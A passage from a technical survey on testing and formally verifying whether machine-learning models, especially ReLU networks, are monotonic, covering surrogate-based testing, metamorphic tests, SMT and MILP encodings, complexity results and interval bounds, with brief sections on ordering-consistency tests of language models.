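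| Gradient boosting | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| AdaBoost | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| LightGBM, monotone mode | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Models with a violation found | 42 | 58 | 68 |

The baselines also found violations in nine models where verification-based testing found none, so at least 77 of the 90 models were not monotonic, and the status of the other 13 is unknown.

Verification-based testing also needed the fewest test pairs. That count favors the method because it excludes the runs used to fit the tree, but the method had the shortest total running time of the three.

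Directed search found violations in the two LightGBM models that both baselines missed. These violations were so rare that verification-based testing had to refit its tree 35 times for one model and 18 times for the other, while 27 of the 90 models needed no refitting. Models therefore still need to be checked even when the training method is meant to guarantee monotonicity. The experiment used LightGBM as it was around 2019, and later versions may behave differently.

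### When the stand-in is wrong

All nine missed models came from two datasets, ERA and ESL. On the other eight datasets, verification-based testing found a violation in every model where a baseline did. The missed models fitted their training data poorly, with accuracy below 0.62, and below 0.3 on ERA. Sharma and Wehrheim tentatively suggest that these datasets are hard to generalise from, and that the decision trees generalised differently from the models they were meant to imitate.

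Such a mismatch can make the search miss real violations, because candidates come only from places where the tree's output falls. If the black box's output falls elsewhere, the candidates fail, and refitting removes the tree's false violations but does not help find the real ones. The baselines don't depend on a tree, so they can still find these violations by chance.

For seven of the 90 models, the first tree had no violations, so the search ended without testing any pairs on the black box.

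The small network f(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.9) shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that a lender approves every applicant who scores at least 1.75. It then approves everyone with an x of at least 0.875, except in a triangle at the corner (1, 1) that covers about 0.04% of the square. If the tester fits a tree to 1,000 uniformly random applicants, there is a 66% chance that none of them comes from that triangle. A tree that only checks whether x is above some threshold near 0.875 then fits all the records. Z3 correctly proves that this tree is monotonic, and the search stops, although the lender would approve an applicant at (0.9, 1) and refuse one at (1, 1). Random pairs would probably miss this too, since 1,000 of them have only about a 7% chance of including a violation.

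Every violation the search reports is real, because the tester has run the actual model on both inputs. If the search finds nothing, the model may still violate monotonicity, even when Z3 has proved that the tree is monotonic. To prove that the network is monotonic, the solver has to work on the network itself. The 3/n bound from random testing doesn't apply to this search, because the tests are not independent random samples.

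### Other stand-ins and other properties

*MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir et al., 2021) extends the method to any property that a user can write as an assumption about inputs and an assertion about outputs. For monotonicity, the assumption is that two inputs differ only by an increase in monotone features, and the assertion is that the larger input gets at least as high an output. The stand-in can be a small neural network instead of a tree. Z3 analyzes only the stand-in, so the size of the tested model does not matter, but inputs with thousands of features would still be difficult.

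Their experiments did not cover monotonicity. The most similar property they tested is a form of fairness, which requires that changing only a person's gender leaves the decision the same. They tried two learning algorithms designed to produce fair classifiers. On a dataset of incomes, the neural stand-in found an average of 5.7 violations for one algorithm, and the tree found none. For the other, the tree found about 81 and the neural stand-in about one. A tester with time should therefore try both stand-ins. When the tested model was a neural network, the neural stand-in usually did better.

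Another line of work makes requirements easier to state but chooses inputs at random. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) introduced a language for properties whose violation takes k runs of a model to demonstrate. Monotonicity is one such property, with k = 2. One specification takes a random record from the COMPAS data, adds between 1 and 10 felonies, discards the result if the total exceeds 20, and requires that the predicted risk of reoffending does not fall. The software turns this into a testing program, which ran 5,000 tests per property. This approach, called metamorphic testing, checks whether outputs relate to each other as they should when nobody knows the correct output for any single input.

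For a neural network trained on COMPAS, adding misdemeanours to a record produced about 620 distinct violations, while removing them produced four. An exhaustive search of the domain would find the same violating pairs in either direction, because each pair can be reached from either record. The counts probably differ because adding offences to real records leads to totals that are rare in the data, where training has constrained the network less. A tester who starts from real records should therefore change them in both directions.

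In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, Wu, E and Chen (2026) applied the same approach to heart disease. They tested three models on 61 patients and counted a fall in predicted risk as a violation only if it exceeded 0.01. Raising a patient's age by five years lowered the neural network's predicted risk for 39% of patients, and worsening an electrocardiogram abnormality lowered it for 77%. These outputs violated the stated requirement, but the requirement may be wrong for some patients, and clinicians had not yet reviewed it.

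Wu and colleagues also deliberately reversed the sign of the blood pressure readings and retrained the models. The violation rate for blood pressure was 0%, because a filter for implausible values had excluded all 61 patients. A report of no violations should therefore include the number of pairs tested.

Changing one feature alone may also be unrealistic. A cancer diagnosis, for example, tends to change other parts of a patient's record. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) tested whether a model for organ transplants predicts better survival after a patient gets cancer, under three assumptions about how other features change. Among simulated patients aged 40 to 59, the violation rate was about 10% under one assumption and over 50% under the other two.

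### Following the gradient

A tester who has the network's weights can use backpropagation to guide the search. The idea is to treat the size of the fall as a quantity to maximise. For the small network, take two inputs with the same y and with x equal to a and b, where a ≤ b, and let

D(a, b, y) = f(a, y) − f(b, y).

The pair is a counterexample if D is positive. The search starts from a random pair. It repeatedly moves a, b and y a small step in the direction that increases D fastest, then corrects any values that have left the square or violate a ≤ b.

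The search works well if (b, y) starts inside the triangle where the slope in x is negative. Raising b increases D, and so does raising y while (a, y) is outside the triangle. Meanwhile, a moves towards the peak of the output. The search ends near a = 0.9, b = 1 and y = 1, the worst violation in the square.

If (b, y) starts outside the triangle, the second unit is off for both inputs and D = 2(a − b). D doesn't depend on y, so the search doesn't move towards the top of the square, where the violations are. It raises a and lowers b until they meet, and stops at D = 0. The tester then has to restart from another random pair.

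About one random start in 100 leads gradient search to the violation, while only one random pair in 2,000 is a violation. But each start requires many runs of the network, and computing slopes at random points takes less computation if the goal is only to detect a violation in this case. The advantage of gradient search is that it enlarges a violation after finding it, so the tester learns how much an applicant could gain by understating their position.

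Searching directly for the lowest slope does not work in a ReLU network because the slope is constant within each region, so a small step does not show where it would be lower. One remedy is to replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, so that inactive units still have some influence, and then test the resulting pair of inputs on the original network. Decision trees pose a similar problem because their output consists of flat steps. Sharma and Wehrheim note that derivative-based methods do not work for every kind of model, and they designed their own method to need only the model's inputs and outputs.

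### Ordering tests on language models

Language models take text as input, so a tester first has to decide what counts as an increase. Sometimes the order follows from logic. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) asks for forecasts of quantities that cannot fall over time, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scores whether forecasts are consistent with the order of thresholds. For example, bitcoin cannot be more likely to exceed $220,000 than $200,000.

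Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, compared claims with more specific and more general versions of the same claims. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o directly for probabilities, it gave the more specific version a lower probability in 66% of cases and the more general version a higher one in 74%. They counted ties as failures, which is stricter than monotonicity requires. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

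For preferences, the order is a matter of judgement. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built "ladders" of seven statements, each with more of some desirable property than the one before. They asked language models to choose between each statement and a fixed alternative, 20 times per pair, and recorded how often the model chose the ladder statement. A ladder passed against an alternative if this rate never fell from one step to the next. With 100 ladders and 30 alternatives, there were 3,000 tests per model. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of them without reasoning and 58.6% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% and 74.3%.

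A difference of one answer in 20 is enough to fail a sequence, so some of these failures may be small fluctuations. The required order is also less certain than in a loan model. Ajayi and colleagues kept only the 100 of 146 ladders that passed an audit in which another language model, GPT-5.5, judged the order of the steps.

Wording is a further complication. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine language models in simulated jobs and raised the stakes over five levels. In one scenario, a chemical spill grows from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They measured how often each model took a given action, with 500 runs at each level. Their measure accepts a steady movement in either direction, so it tests only for reversals. Rewording a scenario without changing its content shifted the rate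 of action by up to 99 percentage points at a single level. In a test with one wording per level, an effect of wording could therefore look like a violation of monotonicity, so Libert and colleagues averaged over five wordings at each level.

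## Exact verification with constraint solvers

A constraint solver can check whether the network itself is monotonic, whereas verification-based testing can prove monotonicity only for a stand-in model. The solver can do this because a ReLU network consists of linear equations and one on-or-off choice per unit. Given enough time, it either finds a violation or proves that the domain contains none.

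The problem has two common encodings. The pair encoding puts two copies of the network in one formula, and the solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. The slope encoding uses a single copy, and the solver searches for the lowest slope.

### The pair encoding

Sivaraman and colleagues use the pair encoding in COMET, their tool for making networks monotonic. For each unit, let z be the weighted sum (including the constant) and v the output. Two implications describe the unit exactly:

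z > 0 → v = z,

z ≤ 0 → v = 0.

The weighted sums are already linear, so the whole network becomes a list of equations and implications. Like the formula for the decision tree in verification-based testing, this one contains the list twice and adds the conditions for a counterexample pair, here in monotone feature i:

xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other feature j, f(x) > f(x′).

The tester gives the formula to an SMT solver. Any solution is a counterexample pair, and if there is no solution, the network is monotonic in feature i. If several features must be monotone and the input domain is a box, one query per feature is enough, by the coordinate-by-coordinate argument. Formulas built from linear inequalities over real numbers are decidable, meaning an algorithm can settle each one in finite time, so the method is sound and complete.

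For the small network f(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.9), the two inputs are (a, y) and (b, y), with a ≤ b. The unit ReLU(x) outputs x on this domain. The other unit can be on or off in each copy of the network, which gives four cases.

| Unit at a | Unit at b | f(a, y) > f(b, y) becomes | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | a > b | none, since a ≤ b |
| on | off | (not needed) | none, since a + y cannot exceed b + y |
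| off | on | 2a + b + 3y > 5.7 | for example a = 0.9, b = 1, y = 1 |
| on | on | b > a | for example a = 0.95, b = 1, y = 1 |

Within each case only linear inequalities remain, and these are easy to solve, but the number of cases can be enormous. Two copies of a network with 100 units have 200 on-or-off choices, and so up to 2²⁰⁰ cases. If a few choices already contradict each other, the solver rules out every case that contains them without checking each one.

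An SMT solver may return any counterexample pair, including one where the output falls by a billionth. To find the worst pair, Sivaraman and colleagues use optimisation modulo theories, an extension of SMT solving that maximises a linear objective. For the small network, maximising f(x) − f(x′) gives the pair (0.9, 1) and (1, 1), where the output falls by 0.1.

### The slope encoding

Liu and colleagues check slopes instead of pairs. In a network with one hidden layer, let the switch sᵢ be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. The slope in monotone feature ℓ is then

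Σᵢ aᵢ·wᵢℓ·sᵢ,

where wᵢℓ is the weight of the feature in unit i and aᵢ is the unit's weight in the output. This is linear in the switches, so finding its minimum is a problem in mixed integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers.

The constraints have to tie each switch to the input. Let zᵢ be the unit's weighted sum, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be numbers such that zᵢ stays between them over the whole domain, with lᵢ negative and uᵢ positive. The constraints are

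zᵢ ≤ uᵢ·sᵢ,

zᵢ ≥ lᵢ·(1 − sᵢ).

If zᵢ is positive, the switch must be 1, because otherwise the upper constraint would require zᵢ ≤ 0. If zᵢ is negative, the lower constraint forces the switch to 0. These are called big-M constraints because the large constant is often written M. For first-layer units, the exact bounds on zᵢ over a box are easy to compute by setting each feature to whichever end of its range makes zᵢ largest or smallest.

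In the small network, the weighted sum of ReLU(x) is never negative, so the tester can fix that unit as on. The sum x + y − 1.9 runs from −1.9 to 0.1. With s as its switch, the problem is to minimise

2 − 3s

subject to

x + y − 1.9 ≤ 0.1·s,

x + y − 1.9 ≥ −1.9·(1 − s),

with x and y between 0 and 1 and s equal to 0 or 1. Setting s = 1 requires x + y ≥ 1.9, which the point (1, 1) satisfies. The minimum is therefore −1, and the network is not monotonic.

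Now suppose that a developer repairs the network by adding a third unit:

f(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.9) + 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.8).

The new weighted sum runs from −1.8 to 0.2. With r as the new unit's switch, the objective becomes 2 − 3s + 3r, and the problem gains the constraints

x + y − 1.8 ≤ 0.2·r,

x + y − 1.8 ≥ −1.8·(1 − r).

The slope could be negative only with s = 1 and r = 0, which is impossible because x + y would have to be at least 1.9 and at most 1.8. The other combinations give slopes of 2 or 5, so the minimum is 2, which certifies that the repaired network is increasing in x over the whole square. The applicant at (1, 1) now scores 2.3 instead of 1.7 and no longer gains by reporting a lower x.

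### Branching and stopping early

MILP solvers use branch and bound. The solver first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. Every solution to the original problem is also a solution to this relaxation, so the relaxation's minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. If the bound is not good enough, the solver picks a switch, makes one copy of the problem with the switch at 0 and another with it at 1, and solves both relaxations. The lower of the two results is a new bound for the whole problem.

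For the repaired network, the relaxation has its minimum where x + y = 1.8. There the constraints allow s to be as high as 1.8/1.9 and r to be 0, so the bound is 2 − 3 × 1.8/1.9 ≈ −0.84. This leaves the question open. The solver then branches on s:

- With s = 0, the slope is 2 + 3r, which is at least 2.
- With s = 1, x + y must be at least 1.9. The constraint x + y − 1.8 ≤ 0.2·r then makes r at least 0.5, so the slope is at least 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5.

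The new lower bound is 0.5, so the solver can stop. This bound proves that no slope is negative, even though the solver has not found the true minimum of 2. A run that exceeds its time limit can also certify monotonicity if its lower bound is nonnegative. The lowest slope found so far cannot certify monotonicity, because it is only an upper bound on the minimum.

The number of branches the solver needs depends on the bounds lᵢ and uᵢ. Suppose the tester used −10 and 10 for both units instead of the exact ranges. These bounds are also valid, but with s = 1 the relaxation allows r to be as low as 0.01, and the bound on that branch drops from 0.5 to −0.97. The solver then has to branch again before it can certify the network. In a network with hundreds of units, loose bounds can make the search many times longer. Bounds that are too narrow are worse, because they exclude real inputs from the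 search and can lead to a false certificate. Good bounds are harder to compute for units in deeper layers, and solvers usually get them from the faster methods that pass ranges through the network layer by layer.

### False alarms at kinks

The slope formula of Liu and colleagues counts a unit as on when its weighted sum is exactly 0, so it can give false alarms at kinks. The big-M constraints are looser still, because they allow the unit to be either on or off at 0, and the solver uses whichever value makes the slope lower.

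Consider, for example,

k(x) = 3·ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1. For positive x this is 3(x + 1) − 2x = x + 3, and for negative x it is 3(x + 1) − 2x = x + 3 again. The function is a straight line with a slope of 1. Its first unit never has a negative sum, so the tester fixes it as on. The slope in the encoding is then

3 − 2s − 2r,

where s is the switch of ReLU(x) and r is the switch of ReLU(−x). At any x other than 0, exactly one of these units is on and the slope is 1. At x = 0 both sums are 0, so the constraints allow both switches to be 1, and the solver reports a minimum of −1.

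False alarms can also arise at the edge of the domain. If the tester had left the switch of ReLU(x + 1) free, the solver could have turned that unit off at x = −1 and reported a slope of −2. The function has that slope just below −1, but those inputs lie outside the domain. In the repaired network, a free switch for ReLU(x) would give a minimum slope of 0 at x = 0 instead of 2. Fixing the switch of every unit whose sum cannot change sign avoids both errors.

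For most networks, kinks inside the domain do not cause false alarms. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, give a condition called general position, which limits how the surfaces where the units switch can overlap. In one dimension, for example, no two units may switch at the same point, as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) do. They prove that in a network in general position, every slope the switches can produce at a kink is the slope of a neighbouring region or a weighted average of such slopes. If all the neighbouring slopes are at least 0, a false alarm is impossible. They also prove that the networks outside general position have measure zero, so a network with randomly drawn weights is almost certain to satisfy the condition. However, rounding stored weights to a few digits or setting many of them to 0 can create exact coincidences that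 violate it.

A false alarm never leads to a false certificate, because the extra combinations can only lower the minimum. But the tester should confirm a reported negative slope with a counterexample pair before rejecting the network. One way is to keep the solver's switches and use a linear program to find the input that satisfies them by the largest margin t. Every unit that is on must have a sum of at least t, every unit that is off must have a sum of at most −t, and the input must be at least t from the edges of the domain. In the original small network, this gives t ≈ 0.033 at x = y ≈ 0.967. That point lies inside the triangle, and raising x there by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.01, which confirms the violation. For k, the constraints include both x ≥ t and −x ≥ t, so the largest t is 0 and the alarm is unconfirmed. The tester can then exclude that combination of switches and run the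 solver again.

The pair encoding does not have this problem. A unit with a sum of 0 outputs 0 whether it counts as on or off, so the solver always compares the network's real outputs.

### Comparing the encodings

| | Pair encoding | Slope encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the network | 2 | 1 |
| On-or-off choices for n units in one layer | 2n | n |
| Result if the network is not monotonic | a counterexample pair | an input and a negative slope, to be confirmed |
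| Result if it is monotonic | proof that no pair exists | the lowest slope or a lower bound on it |
| Features with separate values, such as yes or no | exact | may reject a monotonic network |

The encodings also measure margins differently. The slope encoding gives a rate. The lowest slope in the repaired network is 2, so raising x by 0.1 raises the score by at least 0.2. A negative lowest slope is a poor guide to how far the output can fall. In the original network, the lowest slope is −1 over a range of length 1, which would allow a fall of 1, but the largest fall is only 0.1. The pair encoding measures the fall itself. Suppose a lender tolerates falls of up to 0.15. Replacing the last condition with f(x) > f(x′) + 0.15 leaves the original network's formula without a solution, which proves that the network stays within the tolerance.

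A MILP solver can also handle the pair encoding, using big-M constraints for the units' outputs as well as their switches, but it does not accept strict inequalities such as f(x) > f(x′). The tester can instead require a fall of at least some small ε, which misses smaller falls, or maximise the fall and check whether the maximum is 0.

A margin also helps in training. Liu and colleagues found that when their penalty applied only to negative slopes, the lowest slope always ended up slightly below 0, so they added a small positive constant to the penalty.

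Some features take only discrete values, and the slope between those values is irrelevant. Suppose x in the original small network records whether an applicant owns a home, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. The score is 0 for every applicant with x = 0 and at least 1.7 for every applicant with x = 1, so this network is monotonic in home ownership. The slope encoding would still return −1, because it includes values of x such as 0.95 that no applicant can have. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) uses a MILP formulation that works on discrete inputs, and applies it to a network that estimates the braking distance of an aircraft. The method gives a lower and an upper bound on the share of the domain where monotonicity fails, rather than a single verdict.

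The pair encoding is also more exact when the domain is not a box. For the loan form, where monthly and annual income must be consistent, the tester can add the equation linking the two figures to both inputs in the pair, and let the figures rise together in a single query. The slope encoding still gives valid certificates here, because if no slope is negative, the output cannot fall along the straight line between two forms. But it can reject a monotonic network, because a score might fall when monthly income rises and annual income stays fixed, yet rise when both increase together, as the domain requires.

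### Deeper networks

The pair encoding extends unchanged to deeper networks, since each additional unit only adds its own equation and implications. The slope encoding becomes more complicated. With several hidden layers, a change in the input reaches the output along many paths, and a path contributes to the slope only if every unit on it is on. The slope therefore contains products of switches, which are not linear.

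Liu and colleagues show that adding a binary variable for each path makes the problem linear again. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths, and they expected solvers to be unable to solve a problem of this kind within a limit such as an hour. They therefore verify deep networks in blocks of two layers. Passing this check proves that a network is monotonic, but a monotonic network can still fail it.

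The encoding of Jordan and Dimakis avoids the growth in paths by following backpropagation. It starts at the output and works backwards. Let q be the slope of the network's output with respect to the output of one unit, and suppose that q is known to lie between L and U. The slope with respect to the unit's weighted sum is p = s·q, which equals q if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Four linear inequalities express this product exactly:

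L·s ≤ p ≤ U·s,

q − U·(1 − s) ≤ p ≤ q − L·(1 − s).

The first line gives p = 0 when s = 0, and the second gives p = q when s = 1. The slopes with respect to the previous layer's outputs are weighted sums of these p, so the construction can continue back to the inputs. For the network with three layers of 20 units, this encoding uses 60 switches instead of 8,000 path variables. Jordan and Dimakis developed it to compute Lipschitz constants, which depend on the steepest slopes in a region, but the same constraints work for minimising the slope in a single feature.

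### Running times

The best-known timings for the two encodings date from 2020. Liu and colleagues used a commercial MILP solver on a 48-core computer to verify networks trained on COMPAS, which took under 4 seconds with one hidden layer of 100 units. They considered an exact solution impractical for problems with around 1,000 integer variables. Sivaraman and colleagues needed 48.29 minutes to find the pair of inputs with the largest fall in output for one feature of a network trained on the Auto MPG fuel economy data. Queries that compared other inputs with one given input added only a few seconds.

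These figures do not show that the slope encoding is hundreds of times faster, because the networks, solvers, computers and questions all differed. Finding the largest fall takes more work than checking whether one exists, and Liu and colleagues had trained their networks to be monotonic.

In a more recent case study, *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) checked a much larger network, a wildfire detector for aircraft that has 92,481 parameters and examines small infrared images. The detector's confidence should not fall when the signal of a fire gets stronger against the same background. For each of 2,011 pairs of a background and a fire pattern, the verifier, α,β-CROWN, checked whether any signal between one and two times the original strength gives a lower confidence than the original. It settled every query within five minutes on a single processor, averaging 226 seconds. It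 proved the property for 1,134 pairs and found a counterexample for the other 877 (43.6%).

The queries took about 126 processor-hours in total, but they do not prove monotonicity over the whole domain, because each is anchored at a single image. They were also easier than the network's size suggests. Refaeli and colleagues put an extra linear layer in front of the detector to turn a signal strength into an image, so the verifier had to search over only that one number.

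Their second property requires the detector to recognise a fire for every combination of four quantities, which are the fire's horizontal and vertical position within a pixel, the blur of the sensor and the strength of the signal. Each query had a graphics processor and a four-hour limit, but 1,251 of the 2,011 ran out of time. These queries differ from the one-dimensional ones in more than the number of dimensions, because they don't test monotonicity and they include a second network that imitates the blur. But a proof of monotonicity for a loan model with 28 features has to cover all 28 dimensions at once, so fast results on one-dimensional queries are weak evidence that such a proof is feasible.

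### Complexity for ReLU networks

No known method is fast on every ReLU network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) gives a theoretical reason by proving that deciding monotonicity for these networks is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For monotonicity, the certificate lists which units are on at each of the two inputs in a counterexample pair. Given this list, a linear program quickly finds such a pair. "Complete" means that every other problem in co-NP can be translated into this one, so a method that decided monotonicity quickly for all ReLU networks would solve all of them quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

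Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives an explicit construction for the hardness part. It starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes every clause true. Each clause joins up to three variables or negated variables with "or". Wurm turns the formula into a ReLU network that is monotonic exactly when no such assignment exists.

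The first part is a network g that takes one number per variable and checks the formula. For a variable with input z, the network computes 2z − 1 and 1 − 2z, and limits both to the range from 0 to 1. These values represent the variable and its negation. At z = 1 the variable is true and its negation false, at z = 0 it is the other way round, and at z = ½ both are 0. They are never both positive, so an intermediate input cannot make a statement and its opposite true together. For each clause, the network adds up the values of its statements and limits the sum to at most 1. If there are m clauses, and M is the total over all of them, then

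g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)).

If an assignment satisfies every clause, M reaches m and g reaches 1. If no assignment does, at every input at least one clause has value 0, so M is at most m − 1 and g is 0 everywhere.

The second part adds an input t between 0 and 1 and outputs

ReLU(g(z) − t),

where z now stands for all the variables' inputs together. The required property is that the output never falls as t rises. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, g is always 0 and the output is 0 for every t, so the network is monotonic. If there is a satisfying assignment, g(z) = 1 at the corresponding input, and the output falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1.

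For example, the formula "(p or q) and (not p or not q)" is true when exactly one of p and q is true. At the input for "p true, q false", both clauses have the value 1, so M = 2 and g = 1, and raising t lowers the output. If we add the clauses "(p or not q)" and "(not p or q)", every assignment violates one of the four clauses, so M never exceeds 3, g is always 0, and the network is monotonic in t.

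Even approximating a network's steepest slope can be hard. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under a standard assumption about 3-SAT, any fast algorithm for estimating a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant will, for some networks, be off by more than a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These results concern the hardest networks of each size, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Verifying the repaired network took a single branching step. If the product of the weights along every path from a monotone feature to the output is positive or zero, the signs of the weights alone prove monotonicity. Liu and colleagues found that their trained networks did not meet this condition (in one, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had a negative product), but a solver could still certify them.

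The hard cases also do not depend on perfectly chosen weights. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian on exact verification of ReLU networks after small random changes to every weight. Under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all such networks. But training does not produce networks by encoding a logical formula and adding noise, so this result does not establish how hard trained networks are to verify either. In practice, the tester has to run the solver and see whether it finishes.

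Wurm shows that checking whether a ReLU network is monotonic has the same complexity as checking whether its outputs stay within given limits. Robustness verifiers already do the second check, so a tester can use them for monotonicity after combining two copies of the network into one.

### Smooth activations

Many networks use smooth activations instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. For the usual sigmoidal activations, Wurm shows that deciding monotonicity is ∀ℝ-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities is true for all real values of its variables. That problem is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP, and probably harder. A smooth unit has no on and off states to branch over, so the certificate used for ReLU networks is unavailable.

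Liu and colleagues extend the slope encoding to smooth activations by giving up completeness. They divide the possible values of each weighted sum into intervals and replace the activation's slope on each interval with a constant. They use the smallest slope on the interval for units that increase the network's slope and the largest for units that decrease it, so the result is a lower bound on the network's slope. Switches indicate which interval each sum is in, and the rest is a MILP as before.

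For example, the network 1.1·σ(x) − σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid and x is between 0 and 1, equals 0.1·σ(x), so it is increasing. The slope of σ falls from 0.25 at x = 0 to about 0.197 at x = 1. With a single interval, the lower bound on the network's slope is 1.1 × 0.197 − 0.25 ≈ −0.03, which is too low to show whether the network is increasing. With eight equal intervals, the bound rises to about 0.009, which certifies that it is. The true minimum slope is about 0.02.

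More intervals make the bound more accurate but require more switches. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) analyses a similar scheme for robustness and shows that, under stated conditions, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to the width of the widest interval. For monotonicity, this kind of error matters most when the lowest slope is close to 0. If the lowest slope is 0.02, some finite number of intervals will be enough to prove monotonicity, but if it is exactly 0, the bound may stay slightly negative however many intervals the tester uses.

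## Bounding slopes over regions and splitting the domain

An exact solver spends most of its time working out which on-or-off choices can occur together. A faster method skips that step and computes a range guaranteed to contain the slope at every point of a box. If the lower end of the range is at least 0, the network is monotonic on that box. The method is sound, but it is incomplete because the range is often wider than necessary. When the result is inconclusive, the tester can split the box into smaller ones, where the ranges are narrower, and try again.

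### Interval bounds on the slope

The calculation has a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass, which is the simplest form of bound propagation, finds a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each unit's weighted sum. In the first layer, these bounds come from setting each feature to one end of its range, as in the slope encoding. The unit's output then lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), and the next layer takes these ranges as its inputs. A unit is on throughout the box if l is at least 0, off if u is at most 0, and undecided otherwise.

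The backward pass works like backpropagation, but with ranges in place of numbers. It starts from the output weights. To go back through a unit, it multiplies by 1 if the unit is on, by 0 if it is off, and by the whole range from 0 to 1 if it is undecided. To go back through a layer of weights, it multiplies each range by its weight, swapping the ends if the weight is negative, and adds up the results. With one hidden layer, the lower end of the range for feature ℓ is

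Σ over on units of aᵢ·wᵢℓ + Σ over undecided units of min(0, aᵢ·wᵢℓ).

An undecided unit therefore counts as on if turning it on would lower the slope, and as off if turning it on would raise the slope. The two passes take only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

In the small network f(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.9), the first unit is on over the whole unit square. The second unit's input ranges from −1.9 to 0.1, so it can be on or off. The slope in x therefore lies between 2 − 3 = −1 and 2, and these bounds don't settle whether f is monotone in x.

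We now cut the square at x = 0.9. To the left of the cut, x + y − 1.9 is at most 0, so the second unit is off and the slope is exactly 2. This one calculation certifies 90% of the square. Cutting the remaining strip at y = 0.9 certifies its lower part for the same reason, adding another 9%. In the remaining corner, where x and y are both above 0.9, the second unit can be on or off, so the slope's range is again −1 to 2. The corner covers 1% of the square, and the slope is actually negative in half of it.

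Certifying a box proves only that the output doesn't fall as x rises within that box. The input (0.87, 1) lies in the first certified box, but it forms a counterexample pair with (1, 1) because the path between them crosses the corner. If every box in the domain is certified, no path can cross an uncertified region, so the network is monotonic in x everywhere in the domain.

### Why smaller boxes can recover a proof

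The repaired network, which has the extra term 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.8), is monotonic, but interval bounds on the whole square don't show it. Both units that depend on x + y are undecided, so the interval method computes the lower bound with the harmful unit on and the helpful one off, which gives −1. The upper bound is 5. An exact solver rules out the combination that gives −1, but the interval method allows it because it keeps a separate range for each unit and doesn't account for both depending on the same sum.

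In a small box, the two units can't both be undecided. If a box's width and height add up to at most 0.1, then x + y varies by at most 0.1 within it, so x + y can't go both above 1.9 and below 1.8 in the same box. This means that either the harmful unit is off or the helpful one is on throughout the box, and the slope is at least 2 in both cases. A grid of 400 squares with sides of 0.05 is therefore enough for a proof.

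Far fewer boxes will do if they are in the right places. The three boxes from the small network also certify the repaired one:

| Box | Slope in x, original network | Slope in x, repaired network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −1 to 2 | −1 to 5 |
| x up to 0.9 | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| x above 0.9, y up to 0.9 | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| x and y both above 0.9 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 5 |

Splitting does not always work, however. The function

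3·ReLU(x − y + 1) − 2·ReLU(x − y) + 2·ReLU(y − x)

equals x − y + 3 on the unit square, so its slope in x is 1. Its last two units switch along the same diagonal, and both are undecided in every box that the diagonal crosses, however small. The lower bound in those boxes stays at 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. This is the same exact coincidence that causes false alarms in the slope encoding, and it is just as unlikely in a network whose weights nobody has rounded.

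### Tighter bounds for deeper networks

With several hidden layers, the backward pass itself loses information, because it treats two ranges as independent even when they depend on the same unit. Take the network

f(x, y) = ReLU(p + ½q) + ReLU(2p + 2q − 3), where p = ReLU(x + y) and q = ReLU(1 − x),

on the unit square. Every unit is on except the last, which is undecided; call its switch s. The slope of the output with respect to p is 1 + 2s, which lies between 1 and 3. With respect to q it is ½ + 2s, between 0.5 and 2.5. Raising x raises p and lowers q at the same rate, so the interval method subtracts the second range from the first and gets −1.5 to 2.5. The true slope is (1 + 2s) − (½ + 2s) = ½ everywhere, because s cancels.

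*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) introduced a method that can find such cancellations. If the slope of the output with respect to some unit is already known never to change sign on the box, the method can determine whether the worst case for the final bound has that unit on or off. It fixes the unit in that state, multiplies the weights on either side of it together, and bounds the resulting network, which has one layer fewer. In the example, the merged weight on s is 2 − 2 = 0, and the bound is exactly ½. Where the sign is unknown, RecurJac uses ordinary ranges.

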